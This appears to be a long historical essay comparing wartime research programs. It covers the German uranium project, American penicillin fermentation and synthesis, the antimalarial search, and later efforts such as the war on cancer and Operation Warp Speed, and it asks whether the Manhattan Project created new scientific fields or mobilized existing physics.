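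The best-known evidence about what the Germans understood comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The British reused the recording discs, so only English translations of the parts that seemed relevant survive. The transcripts stayed secret until the early 1990s.

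On August 6 the scientists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg didn't believe it and argued that the Americans could not have obtained two tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg had once told him that 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg made serious errors when he tried to explain the calculation. He admitted that he had never worked out the critical mass because he had "never believed one could get pure 235". Eight days later he gave the others a lecture with an essentially correct theory of the bomb.

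The lecture suggests that Heisenberg could have done the calculation years earlier if he had thought it worth doing. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos, concluded from the transcripts that he had never done it before. Meyer proposed that Heisenberg knew the right figure and was hiding it from the British so he could bargain with it. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), Gottstein thinks Heisenberg had forgotten a rough estimate after three years of other work. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defense, but this explanation needs the fewest assumptions.

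The critical mass probably mattered less to the German project's slow progress than Peierls thought. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he believed the Germans overestimated the difficulty of a bomb because they had never estimated the critical mass carefully. But in early 1942 an anonymous report to the army put it at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a narrower range than American reviewers had given the previous November. That June a field marshal asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. So at the time of the decision, German officials were not being told that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235.

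The Germans lacked a convincing account of how an atomic bomb would work. Popp, de Klerk and Reed consider the absence of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb program. The army's main technical review, from February 1942, doesn't discuss splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons. Compton's American committee had missed the same point in May 1941, but it had the British analysis within months, while the Germans had nobody to correct them.

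The Germans did even less with plutonium. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, realized that a reactor would produce a new element that could serve as an explosive without isotope separation. An American paper that reached Berlin soon afterward identified the long-lived element as number 94, later called plutonium. The army's review praises plutonium's possibilities in the introduction but cites no research on it.

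Making even a trace of plutonium for study required either a reactor or a cyclotron, and Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg didn't start running until 1944. Occupied Paris and Copenhagen each had one. The German physicist in charge of the Paris machine had agreed with Joliot to keep it out of military work. Heisenberg blocked plans to move the Copenhagen machine to Germany and, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, protected it again in 1944 for the physicists still working there.

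The reactor designs had flaws too. In a good design, neutrons leave the uranium quickly and slow down in the moderator before returning to it. Heisenberg arranged the uranium in plates, so a neutron traveling along a plate stayed in the metal too long. Diebner's cubes worked better, but Heisenberg kept using plates for years because they made the calculations easier. When he adopted cubes, at Haigerloch, he probably placed them too close together. But two Manhattan Project physicists who studied the German work after the war judged its approach to reactors "in no way inferior to ours". According to Popp and de Klerk, Heisenberg would still have needed more heavy water and uranium at Haigerloch.

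### Expulsion and rivalry

About a quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave their posts in 1933. Popp and de Klerk doubt that the loss crippled the uranium project, because the physicists who remained were well able to do the work. Refugees at Los Alamos had a high opinion of their former colleagues. Eugene Wigner feared that Germany could have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942.

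Counting professors probably understates the loss, though. Frisch had worked in Hamburg and Peierls had studied under Heisenberg. As refugees in Britain, they wrote the argument that Germany lacked. Nobody knows whether they would have written it in Germany. Popp, de Klerk and Reed suggest that the two men may have wanted to be useful to the country that had taken them in.

The German military also drafted scientists it might have exempted. In 1941 it called up ten younger employees of the Berlin physics institute, including nearly all the doctoral students working directly on uranium. The theorist Paul Müller, who had confirmed Heisenberg's conclusion that a bomb needed almost pure uranium-235, died on the Russian front in March 1942.

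Those who remained competed for materials. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tons of frozen carbon dioxide from industry to use as a moderator, and asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could spare. They sent 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide would have produced a self-sustaining reaction. This seems optimistic, since Fermi needed more than 50 tons of uranium and 400 tons of graphite. Karl Wirtz, who built piles with Heisenberg, was more cautious. He thought Harteck would probably have shown that neutrons multiplied, and that this would have changed the course of the project.

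German laboratories were short of uranium for most of the war, although the country was not. German companies took 370 tons of uranium oxide from Belgium after the invasion of 1940, and none of it went to the Uranium Club. By his own account, Speer released about 1,200 tons of uranium in 1943 for making ammunition.

Germany split its heavy water among three lines of experiments. Wirtz believed that combining all the supplies could have produced a working reactor. But all the heavy water Germany obtained during the war came to less than a third of what the first American heavy-water reactor used, so pooling it might not have been enough. American groups competed too, and in 1942 some leaders wanted to fund only Lawrence's method, but the government could afford to fund all the serious candidates. German rivalries did more damage because there was so little to share, so that damage was partly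 a result of the small budget.

### Could Germany have afforded a bomb?

Popp, de Klerk and Reed use the costs of American plants to judge what Germany could have built, and they rule out a uranium bomb. The Oak Ridge plants cost $1.2 billion, and plants that large in Germany would have been easy targets for Allied bombers. German attempts to separate isotopes had also gone poorly. By the autumn of 1941 Harteck's group had given up on thermal diffusion and begun work on a centrifuge, which never got past the experimental stage.

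The plutonium plant at Hanford cost about $390 million, which was about half of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket, allowing for exchange rates. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, two hundred times the budget of the uranium project, and relied on some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, about a third of whom died. Germany could therefore put enormous resources into an unproven weapon when its leaders wanted one. The article concludes that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had begun a determined program by about the middle of 1940, although the chance of success was very low. This best case assumes no major delays, and the American program had several.

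Nobody proposed a crash program in 1940, when Germany had just defeated France and hardly seemed to need a new weapon. By the time the army reconsidered, in the winter of 1941, it wanted results within months. Bombing and shortages later delayed the centrifuge and drove laboratories out of Berlin, but they can't explain why the project was small in 1940 and 1941, before the war had severely disrupted life in Germany.

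The judgment that a bomb would come too late was correct. The United States spent hundreds of times as much, and its factories were not bombed, yet it did not test its first weapon until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Heisenberg later argued that the Allies would have won sooner by putting the same effort into aircraft and tanks.

German scientists also had strong personal reasons to be cautious. Abraham Esau, a physicist who ran the project for part of the war, warned colleagues not to talk too much about a bomb, because they could spend years "behind barbed wire" if they promised one and failed. After the war, Heisenberg gave a similar reason for keeping expectations low. American scientists such as those on Compton's committee could offer a date for the bomb and risk embarrassment, but not arrest, if they missed it.

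The two sides also had different beliefs about the enemy. Bush and his colleagues couldn't rule out a German bomb, which gave them a strong reason to fund their own project even though it might not succeed. Heisenberg thought a bomb was probably beyond the Allies' means as well as Germany's. The German scientists held at Farm Hall still believed they were ahead until they heard the news from Hiroshima.

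### The dispute over motives

The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of the American mission that searched for the German project. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, he concluded that Germany had no serious bomb program and that Heisenberg had confused a bomb with a runaway reactor. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk gave a more flattering account, in which German physicists secretly kept the bomb from Hitler for moral reasons. Thomas Powers supported a version of this account in *Heisenberg's War* (1993).

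Heisenberg had given Jungk interviews, but afterward wrote to tell him that he didn't want readers to think he had resisted Hitler. Jungk printed only the complimentary part of the letter in the Danish edition. Max von Laue, one of the physicists at Farm Hall, later complained that his colleagues had developed a shared version of events there. The transcripts show this happening. When von Weizsäcker suggested that they hadn't really wanted to make a bomb and could have succeeded with the Americans' dedication, Hahn replied, "I do not believe that."

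The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the transcripts, concluded that the Germans had known a few general principles and left the hard problems alone because a bomb looked too big and too expensive. "Morality had nothing to do with it", in his view. The historian Mark Walker puts more emphasis on the work they did, arguing that the scientists did as much as they could with what they had, while the state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. Whether the Germans tried to build a bomb therefore depends on whether research without that industrial effort counts as trying.

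Popp and de Klerk reject Walker's account of the scientists' effort. In 2023 they listed a dozen oddities, including Harteck's missing uranium, the lack of cyclotrons and the neglect of plutonium. They argued that because every one slowed the project, "there must have been a strategy". Heisenberg's statements give this some support. He admitted opposing Harteck's experiment and said he had feared that somebody would say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb". He also turned down Speer's offer to build large cyclotrons, citing a lack of experience, although Bothe's group had enough experience to start on one.

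However, most of this testimony dates from after the war, when Heisenberg stood to benefit from having been reluctant. A small, cautious project with little interest in weapons would have left the same gaps as a deliberate strategy. The scientists can't all have been reluctant, since Harteck and von Weizsäcker both told the army about possible explosives. Popp, de Klerk and Reed are more careful in the 2026 article, where they write "We will never know" about the scientists' motives.

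Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 leaves open whether moral reluctance slowed the German project. Heisenberg told Gottstein in 1969 that he had wanted to ask whether physicists on both sides might agree not to build bombs, and that Bohr cut him off. In letters that he drafted at least 16 years after the meeting and never sent, Bohr recalled that Heisenberg had been certain of German victory and had spent two years on the uranium problem. Bohr took this as a sign that Germany was building a bomb. Gottstein thinks both memories are accurate and that the two men misunderstood each other. Even if Heisenberg meant well, the army had its own reasons to drop the project a few months later. Moral reluctance may have influenced what Heisenberg chose not to pursue, but there is little sign that it determined how much Germany spent.

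### Belief and the scale of effort

The physics available in 1939 was not enough to produce a fast program. In mid-1942, the best German and American piles gave similar results. Six months later Fermi had a self-sustaining reaction, mainly because the American government had decided that a bomb could be built in time for use in the war and had paid for hundreds of tons of graphite and uranium. The German government had concluded the opposite, so its physicists kept dividing up small deliveries of heavy water. Their small program then produced few results that might have changed the government's conclusion.

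Believing in the bomb wasn't enough either. In 1941 British physicists had the strongest case for it, but Nagamiya notes that German bombing and a shortage of money made large separation plants impractical in Britain. The British had to rely on American industry.

A single comparison between Germany and the United States can't show which cause mattered most, because the two countries differed in nearly all of them. The causes also affected one another. Expelling Jewish scientists helped deprive Germany of a convincing argument for the bomb. Without one, the budget stayed small, and the small budget made rivalries worse. With purer graphite, Heisenberg might have had a working reactor by 1943 and a better case to take to Speer. But Speer might still have preferred rockets, and by then it was probably too late to build a plutonium industry under Allied bombing.

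## What happened in wartime programs whose science was less ready?

Germany and the United States started with nearly the same physics and got very different results. The OSRD's medical programs allow a comparison within a single American agency, which ran them at the same time and with the same urgency but knew much more about some of the problems than about others. The Committee on Medical Research, the OSRD's medical branch, authorized about $25 million in contracts during the war, less than a quarter of what the Radiation Laboratory received. For both bacterial infections and malaria, it pursued two approaches at once, one of which needed far less new science than the other.

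### Growing penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mold was killing the bacteria on a culture plate. Few people took an interest in the active substance, penicillin, until a group at Oxford University under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified some of it. In 1940 they showed that it protected infected mice, and in early 1941 they tried it on six patients. Florey couldn't persuade British drug companies to produce more, so in July 1941 he and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help.

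The main problem was now quantity, and American industry already had much of the technique. Companies were growing molds in large vats to make citric acid, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. Pfizer had started in 1919, and *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) dates its use of deep tanks to 1923. At Oxford the penicillin mold grew only on the surface, but a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, grew it throughout the liquid in deep tanks. The laboratory also fed it a by-product of making corn starch, which increased production tenfold, according to *Penicillin* (Mailer and Mason). In 1943 a moldy cantaloupe from Peoria supplied a much more productive strain. Heatley had developed a sensitive test of penicillin's strength, so researchers could tell which changes helped, and the improvements multiplied, as they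 did in radar.

The committee's chairman, the pharmacologist A. N. Richards, had to persuade reluctant companies to join. Most built their plants with their own money, while the government helped them get equipment and arranged for them to share information without breaking antitrust law. In March 1942 a single patient used half the American supply. The table shows monthly production after that, using Gross and Sampat's figures and their estimate that one patient needed about a million units.

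| Date | US production per month | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1943 | 425 million units | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

Gross and Sampat date the first figure to December 1943, but it must be earlier. HistoryNet puts total 1943 production at 21 billion units, which would be impossible if production had risen to only 425 million a month by December. Time's *Science* column reported in 1944 that American plants had made 100 billion units in May, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which puts production in May 1943 at 400 million.

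The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1, so a patient's treatment went from about $200 to less than $10.

For most of this time nobody knew the structure of natural penicillin, although Gross and Sampat call it a known molecule. Manufacturers didn't need to know the structure because the mold synthesized the penicillin. The cavity magnetron had also worked before anyone could explain it in detail.

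### Making penicillin without the mold

In 1941 growing enough penicillin looked doubtful because yields were low, costs were high and the product was full of impurities. Richards therefore also backed an attempt to synthesize it from simpler chemicals. *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short 2021) describes biochemists in both countries as quite optimistic at first, and some scientists promised results within months. The OSRD enlisted nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Its contracts with companies usually provided no money and served mainly to help them exchange information and license patents. John Sheehan, a chemist who had worked at Merck, later estimated that at least 1,000 chemists took part.

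Chemists working on penicillin started without a reliable list of the elements in the molecule. Penicillin contains sulfur, but early publications said it didn't. Swann notes that the Oxford chemists got a positive test for sulfur and still left it out of their formulas. In September 1943 a trade newspaper reported that chemists doubted whether pure penicillin contained nitrogen, which it does. British and American laboratories also had trouble confirming each other's results because their molds produced slightly different forms of penicillin.

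In late 1943 Chain and Edward Abraham proposed that the penicillin molecule contained a ring of four atoms, now called a beta-lactam ring. Chemists at Merck couldn't confirm it. The argument continued until about January 1945, when Dorothy Hodgkin's X-ray studies at Oxford showed that the ring was there. She worked out the positions of the atoms from the way penicillin crystals scattered X-rays.

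The ring was also the main obstacle to making the drug. The bonds around its atoms would normally be about 110 to 120 degrees apart, but a four-atom ring forces them to about 90 degrees. The resulting strain means that even a weak acid or base can break the ring open. According to FutureLearn, wartime chemists could make the molecule with the ring still open relatively easily, but they couldn't work out how to close it. *Synthesis of Penicillin V* (Carreira and Richter, 2019) explains that they couldn't substitute a sturdier ring either, because penicillin's power against bacteria comes from the ring's unstable bond.

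Chemists did synthesize some penicillin. In January 1944 Merck combined two smaller molecules and got a trace of it, and an Oxford group did the same two months later. In 1946 a team under Vincent du Vigneaud isolated the synthetic product. But nobody had found a practical way to manufacture penicillin by synthesis, and the US government had withdrawn its support by December 1945.

Sheehan, by then at MIT, took up the problem again in 1948. He had concluded that a synthesis was possible but that no existing technique would work. He had no competitors, because most chemists thought the task too difficult or no longer necessary. He succeeded in 1957.

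Sheehan's small group eventually did what about 1,000 chemists had failed to do during the war. He had the advantages of nine years and a known structure, which the wartime chemists had spent most of their time establishing. Still, his success suggests that the wartime program wasn't short of chemists. The work was serial, because they had to know the structure before they could plan a synthesis properly, and then somebody had to invent a gentle enough way to close the ring.

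Chemists later used the wartime results to develop semi-synthetic penicillins, in which a mold makes part of the molecule and chemists change the rest. These became important drugs starting in the late 1950s. The wartime program may also have done some harm, because companies reportedly hesitated to build fermentation plants that a successful synthesis would have made worthless. The Air Force's choice between fighter prototypes doesn't include this drawback of running parallel routes.

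### Fourteen thousand compounds

The usual treatment for malaria was quinine, which comes from tree bark. When Japan captured Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all of its supply, just as it was sending soldiers to fight in regions where malaria was common.

A substitute, atabrine, already existed. The German company I.G. Farben had developed it between the wars, and it had been on sale in the United States. But the American version discolored the skin and upset the stomach, and soldiers didn't want to take it. Researchers had to find out whether these effects came from the drug itself or from the way American manufacturers made it. In 1943 they judged atabrine safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to use it. By 1944 malaria cases had dropped sharply.

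At the same time, the committee supported a search for something better. Chemists couldn't predict which compounds would work against the malaria parasite, so they tried as many as they could. Laboratories tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Some of the committee's human trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which today's rules would not permit.

The search for malaria drugs produced chloroquine, which transformed treatment of the disease after the war but arrived too late to be useful during it. Many laboratories could test compounds in parallel, but each promising compound still had to be tested in animals, then in people, then in field trials.

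The search for antimalarials did better than the penicillin synthesis, although it also began with large gaps in knowledge. Researchers could make a compound, give it to an infected animal and see whether the animal improved, without understanding why. The penicillin chemists had no such candidates to test, because nobody had yet developed the reaction they needed.

### Cancer and COVID-19

People who called for a "war on cancer" around 1970 cited the Manhattan Project as a model, and the US government launched the campaign in 1971. Congress pressed the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, to use contracts with set deliverables and timetables instead of open-ended grants, according to Mowery, Nelson and Martin's *Technology policy and global warming*.

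Biologists knew very little about what makes a cell cancerous, and they didn't identify the first mutated gene behind a human cancer until 1982. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, but much of that increase came from earlier smoking, so it is a poor measure of the research. Cancer is also many diseases, so no single discovery could have ended the program the way the Trinity test ended the race for a bomb. The contracts themselves probably weren't the main problem, since early federal computing research was very successful and Mowery and colleagues describe it as organized in much the same way.

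The COVID-19 vaccines were developed much faster. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the first vaccine that December. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and explicitly modeled it on the Manhattan Project. The program backed several vaccines in parallel and paid to manufacture them before anyone knew which would work.

The first two vaccines to reach Americans used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. These vaccines tell a person's cells to make the virus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Three of the main difficulties had been solved before 2020:

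- In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the RNA so that the body wouldn't attack it as an intruder.
- By 2017 researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had found how to hold the spike protein in the shape that a vaccine needs.
- In 2018 regulators approved the first drug to use tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells.

These allowed Moderna to begin testing its vaccine in people in March 2020, two months before the government announced Warp Speed. The program used existing science and helped with trials and manufacturing. The pandemic also shortened the trials, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough cases to compare.

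Gross and Sampat point out that there was no program like Operation Warp Speed for treatments, diagnostic tests, or safety in schools and workplaces. Slow progress in those areas therefore can't show whether their science was less ready.

### Where the wartime model applies

Gross and Sampat think the wartime model is most useful in acute crises, when losses can get out of control without quick action. They consider the OSRD as a whole a better example than the Manhattan Project, because it managed dozens of urgent problems at once and organized the work differently for each. It concentrated radar research in one laboratory because the parts of a radar set depend on one another, and it spread the search for malaria drugs across many laboratories because they could test compounds separately. When a problem was both important and uncertain, it funded several approaches at once.

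The OSRD mostly avoided basic research. Conant wrote after the war that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The agency made an exception for fission because the possible benefit was so large.

Gross and Sampat also see limits to the OSRD model, because research is now spread across far more companies, universities and countries than in 1940, and the OSRD had one main customer, the military. They warn that much of the evidence about the agency comes from people who ran it and had their own views on how the government should fund science after the war.

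Mowery and two colleagues raise a stronger objection, directed at calls for a Manhattan Project for climate change. They argue that the Manhattan Project developed one specific technology for one customer, the government, which also funded and ran the work. Millions of users around the world would have to adopt clean energy technologies, and they already own equipment that works. Early versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable, and they improve as people use them. They conclude that governments need to support adoption as well as research, and put a price on carbon emissions so that cleaner technologies can compete.

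This objection would hold even if all the science were ready. With Atabrine, for example, a general could tell soldiers to take a drug they disliked. Gross and Sampat largely agree with the objection, but they think the OSRD is a somewhat better model for climate research because it served many military users and helped them adopt new equipment.

### What else could explain the results?

The two penicillin programs are the closest comparison. They had the same purpose and agency, and some of the same companies, so the difference in starting knowledge probably explains much of the difference in results. But the tasks also differed in that a company that solved half of its production problems still had some penicillin to sell, while a chemist who had completed half of a synthesis had no drug.

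Poor exchange of information between Britain and the United States also hindered the synthetic program, which for a long time couldn't get enough natural penicillin for its experiments. The government ended it after fermentation had succeeded, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with several more years of support. Chloroquine would probably have seemed less late if atabrine had failed.

Bush's choice of projects makes the OSRD's record look better too. His first condition was that a project help win the war, and he favored the atomic bomb over advanced rockets because the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. An agency that chooses this way will have more successes than one that has to take on the most important problems.

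Industrial capacity also mattered. British scientists led the early work on penicillin, but *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article, describes how air raids and shortages of workers and materials held back production in Britain. American manufacturers also faced shortages and sometimes competed with Manhattan Project laboratories for equipment, according to MIT Technology Review, but their factories were not being bombed. In Germany, the chemical industry had invested heavily in sulfa drugs, an earlier treatment for infections, and was slow to take up penicillin. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, they had about 300 billion units of penicillin. The German company that had worked on it since 1942 could make only enough to dust on shallow wounds.

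## Did the programs create new fields or mobilize existing physics?

The OSRD's quickest medical successes came from applying existing knowledge. Several historians and veterans describe the atomic bomb project the same way, as an enormous effort to apply physics that was finished before the money arrived. Other historians, and scientists at Los Alamos, point to how much was still unknown in 1942.

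### The case for mobilization

Martin and Halina write that "very little nuclear physics had to be done" for the bomb, because physicists had worked out the structure of the nucleus and the principles of fission during the 1930s. The project still faced a difficult but clear technical problem, which was to obtain enough of the right kind of atom and pack them into a small enough space to explode. They say people remember the bomb as a triumph of physics because the public heard mostly about the physics. The government classified the answers to the technical problems, but nuclear physicists published their basic research before and after the war.

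Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist writing in Scientific American, ranks engineering first and chemistry second, ahead of physics, in most of the Manhattan Project. Even at Los Alamos, where physicists mattered most, implosion depended on explosives precise enough to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly, and a chemist, Kistiakowsky, led that work. Jogalekar was objecting to comparisons between the Manhattan Project and a proposed program to map the brain, which he argues is more like the study of atoms and nuclei in the 1930s. Small groups did that research well, and he finds it hard to imagine them doing it inside a secret military project with a single goal.

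Jogalekar quotes Feynman as saying that the Manhattan Project "was not really science". Feynman's wording in *Los Alamos From Below* is milder: "that was not much science; it was mostly engineering." He was talking about Los Alamos in particular, and acknowledged that it did a "little bit" of science.

Oppenheimer was harsher, telling Congress in 1945 that the wartime work "was not science" and describing its spirit as one of "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known", according to Time. Bush agreed in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to the president (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023), that most war research had applied existing knowledge. Both men knew the work better than almost anyone, but they also had reasons to play down what scientists had learned during the war. Oppenheimer was arguing against wartime controls on peacetime physics,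 and Bush was asking the government to pay for basic research.

Goldberg takes the argument furthest, denying that the bomb was a "science-based technology". In his view, new technology needs only earlier technology, as when people built steam engines before anyone had a science of heat. The cavity magnetron fits this description fairly well, but plutonium doesn't, because physicists predicted its usefulness from theory before anyone had made it.

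### The case for creation

*Critical Assembly* (1993), a technical history of Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson, Paul Henriksen, Roger Meade and Catherine Westfall, presents the laboratory as the origin of a new approach to large-scale research. Scientists there borrowed techniques from engineers, worked in teams that mixed disciplines, and used trial and error to meet their deadlines.

The historian Peter Galison thinks this experience permanently changed American physicists. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Peter Galison’s Interview*, he cites John Wheeler, who came to respect how DuPont's engineers built in spare capacity and scaled up in stages. Galison traces the large postwar physics laboratories, such as Brookhaven and Fermilab, to this alliance. If he is right, the war produced a new way of organizing research that many fields could use.

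Mark Chadwick makes the case by surveying the results, which include advances in nuclear measurement, shock-wave calculation, computing and plutonium metallurgy, as well as several less familiar ones. For example, chemists learned to work out the size of a nuclear explosion from its debris. The research on explosives later helped mining and oil companies, and engineers who design rocket stages to separate in flight.

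### What counts as science

The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree about which to call science. Martin and Halina list getting plutonium to detonate properly among the project's technical problems. Chadwick counts much of the work that solved it, including the studies of shock waves and of plutonium itself, as scientific breakthroughs.

The mobilization view is right if science means finding the basic principles of nature, because nobody had to revise quantum mechanics or discover a new force to build the bomb. But in early 1943 nobody knew the density of plutonium or how often plutonium from a reactor would split on its own, so the view is wrong if science means any knowledge that somebody has to discover. A laboratory history in Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* is consistent with both conclusions. Physicists understood the theory of the bomb "in its outlines" when the laboratory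 opened, but "much remained to be done".

The broader meaning is more useful to someone planning a research program, because work can stop for lack of a measurement as well as for lack of a theory. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun because of a measurement. Martin and Halina's claim is too strong even for nuclear physics, since Los Alamos spent about two years measuring how neutrons interact with uranium and plutonium. They could fairly reply that these measurements supplied numbers without changing the principles.

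### Five fields

A research program can produce many discoveries without founding a field, so the table shows whether wartime work in each of five subjects produced new concepts, whether it produced new methods, and whether specialists continued it after 1945.

| Subject | New concepts | New methods | Specialists after 1945 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave physics | Few | Many | Many, largely in universities | Mobilized; new fields grew from it after the war |
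| Reactor physics | Several | Many | Many, in government laboratories and industry | Created |
| Computational hydrodynamics | A few, one of them unused until 1948 | Several | A small group, publishing little at first | Begun in wartime, created afterward |
| Plutonium metallurgy | Few | Some, mostly adapted | Yes, in a few government laboratories | Created, as a branch of metallurgy |
| Health physics | Some | Many | Yes, with their own society and journal | Created |

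Microwave physics is the clearest case of mobilizing existing physics. The Radiation Laboratory's physicists already had the equations for radio waves in pipes, and they added components and ways of detecting weak signals. Most of the new science, such as nuclear magnetic resonance and microwave spectroscopy, came when they went home with those skills and could choose their own problems. The transistor may be another example. Hoddeson's *Research on crystal rectifiers during World War II and the invention of the transistor* (1994) examines its connection with the crystals in radar receivers.

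Reactor physics was arguably a wartime creation, although Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933. No working reactor existed before December 1942, and some effects, such as the buildup of xenon, appear only in a reactor running at high power. New designs followed quickly. The world's third reactor, which started at Los Alamos in 1944, was the first to use enriched uranium and the first to use liquid fuel, in the form of a solution. After the war Los Alamos built the first fast reactor, a type that has no moderator. Wartime research in Montreal on heavy-water reactors contributed to CANDU, Canada's design for nuclear power stations. Physicists had the theory of the reactor before the Army arrived in 1942, but federal contracts had paid for much of that work.

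Computational hydrodynamics, the calculation of how fluids and shock waves move, is harder to judge. Von Neumann's wartime scheme calculated positions at the boundaries between layers and pressures in the middle of each layer. According to Morgan and Archer, programmers still use this arrangement, called a staggered grid. They also consider Peierls and Skyrme's separate treatment of the shock front revolutionary for its time. But neither Peierls nor Skyrme published the scheme in a journal, and few people outside the project could learn from it. The subject became a field open to others only after Richtmyer and von Neumann published their 1950 paper on artificial viscosity.

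The metallurgists who studied plutonium applied mostly old ideas about phases and alloys to a new material, but they did leave successors. Los Alamos is still the US Department of Energy's center for plutonium research, and the 2019 edition of the *Plutonium Handbook* has seven volumes. The specialty has always depended on governments because hardly anyone else can obtain the metal.

Health physics borrowed its first exposure limits from prewar medicine, so its concepts were less new than its success might suggest. It does best on the third part of the test, because its founders were physicists who took a new job title, kept it after the war and trained others. This closely matches the National Academies' description of how a discipline begins.

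The third part of the test also depends on money. Goldberg notes that several of the Manhattan Project's research centers became the core of the national laboratories. The government also kept paying for weapons and reactors. If that funding had stopped in 1945, at least the plutonium metallurgists would have had to find other work, and their subject would count here as a wartime project that ended.

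### What haste cost science

Feynman remembered colleagues abandoning their own research and pulling equipment out of several experiments to build one machine for separating uranium. "All science stopped during the war", he said, except the little done at Los Alamos. He exaggerated, since Rabi protected some open-ended research at the Radiation Laboratory. But Bush described the same pattern across the country, writing in 1945 that "we have been living on our fat".

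Universities had also stopped training most of the people who could rebuild the stock of knowledge. The armed forces took all physically fit graduate students except those doing war research, and most young men ready to study science in college could not start. Bush thought that none of America's allies had done anything so radical, and as far as he knew, none of its enemies had either. He estimated that, because of the war, about 150,000 fewer students had earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and that by 1955 the country would be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees. Because a doctorate took at least six years from the start of college, a student who finished high school in 1945 would not be ready for research until at least 1951.

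Time added the two figures and reported a loss of 167,000 potential scientists and doctors. This total probably counts some people twice, since someone who missed a doctorate because of the war may also have missed a bachelor's degree. Bush's figure for 1955 was also a forecast, made to support a request for scholarships. Still, the war did delay training, and money spent in 1945 couldn't undo that delay.

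Secrecy did a different kind of damage, because the OSRD kept groups from knowing much about one another's work. Bush admitted that this prevented the exchange of ideas that research depends on. He reported numerous cases in which separate groups had made the same discovery, and some of that effort was presumably wasted. Secrecy also didn't hide the program completely. After the war, many scientists outside it said that the sudden disappearance of papers on nuclear physics had led them to guess that it existed.

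The bomb project's secrets also lasted longest. By the summer of 1945 the armed services had allowed medical researchers to publish several hundred articles, and the Radiation Laboratory's books began to appear in 1947. Martz and colleagues cite a history of the wartime metallurgy that a metals magazine published in 1954. Los Alamos declassified the main reports on shock-wave calculation only decades after the war. Other researchers eventually published methods similar to Peierls and Skyrme's, and Morgan and Archer could not find the details of Peierls's version. Martin and Halina are right that secrecy hid the engineering, but here it also hid new science, which may be one reason the mobilization view seems so convincing.

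Deadlines also led scientists to put off understanding things they could already use. Trial and error often worked, and *Critical Assembly* treats it as a deliberate response to the schedule. Putting off the study of plutonium alloys and the development of artificial viscosity did the bomb project little harm, and other people did that work later.

### Would peacetime have reached the same results?

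When separate groups have the same idea without contact, it would probably have appeared even if one of them had never existed. Several of the wartime ideas arose this way. Around 1940, physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain realized that the element later called plutonium could be useful, and Chadwick's collection includes a little-known British paper on the subject from that year. Purcell's and Bloch's groups detected nuclear magnetic resonance independently. In 1944 Howard Emmons published a method for handling shock waves in the flow of air over surfaces. It differed a good deal from Peierls and Skyrme's secret methods but also treated the shock separately.

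Implosion is a less certain example. The German military considered it for nuclear weapons early on, and the German researcher Guderley wrote a paper on the hydrodynamics of implosion in 1942. Chadwick reports a suggestion that von Neumann had heard something of the German work, but nobody has found direct evidence that the Manhattan Project knew of Guderley's paper.

Bush saw no reason to doubt that scientists in other countries would in time rediscover everything the United States was keeping secret. But he didn't say how long that would take, and independent discovery can't establish this either, especially when many of the people involved were working for a government at war.

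The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about when some American scientists had expected. That bomb also came from a crash program, and its scientists had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos as Peierls's assistant. The 1949 date is therefore weak evidence of how long the work would have taken without the Manhattan Project.

Prewar budgets give a better idea of the peacetime pace. According to Goldberg, most American physicists before the war fitted their research around full teaching loads or did it in the summer. Bush estimated that U.S. colleges and universities spent a total of $31 million on scientific research in 1940. Los Alamos spent slightly more than that per year, including the cost of its town. The plutonium plant at Hanford cost as much as twelve years of university research at the 1940 rate.

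This suggests that the war sped up some fields much more than others. Microwave spectroscopy had already begun in the 1930s, and it needed equipment that a university might have bought or built within several years. Plutonium metallurgy needed a reactor to make enough of the metal. Somebody might have built one in peacetime to power ships, but without the fear of a German bomb, the government would have had much less reason to hurry. Health physics would probably have grown only as fast as the reactors that made it necessary.

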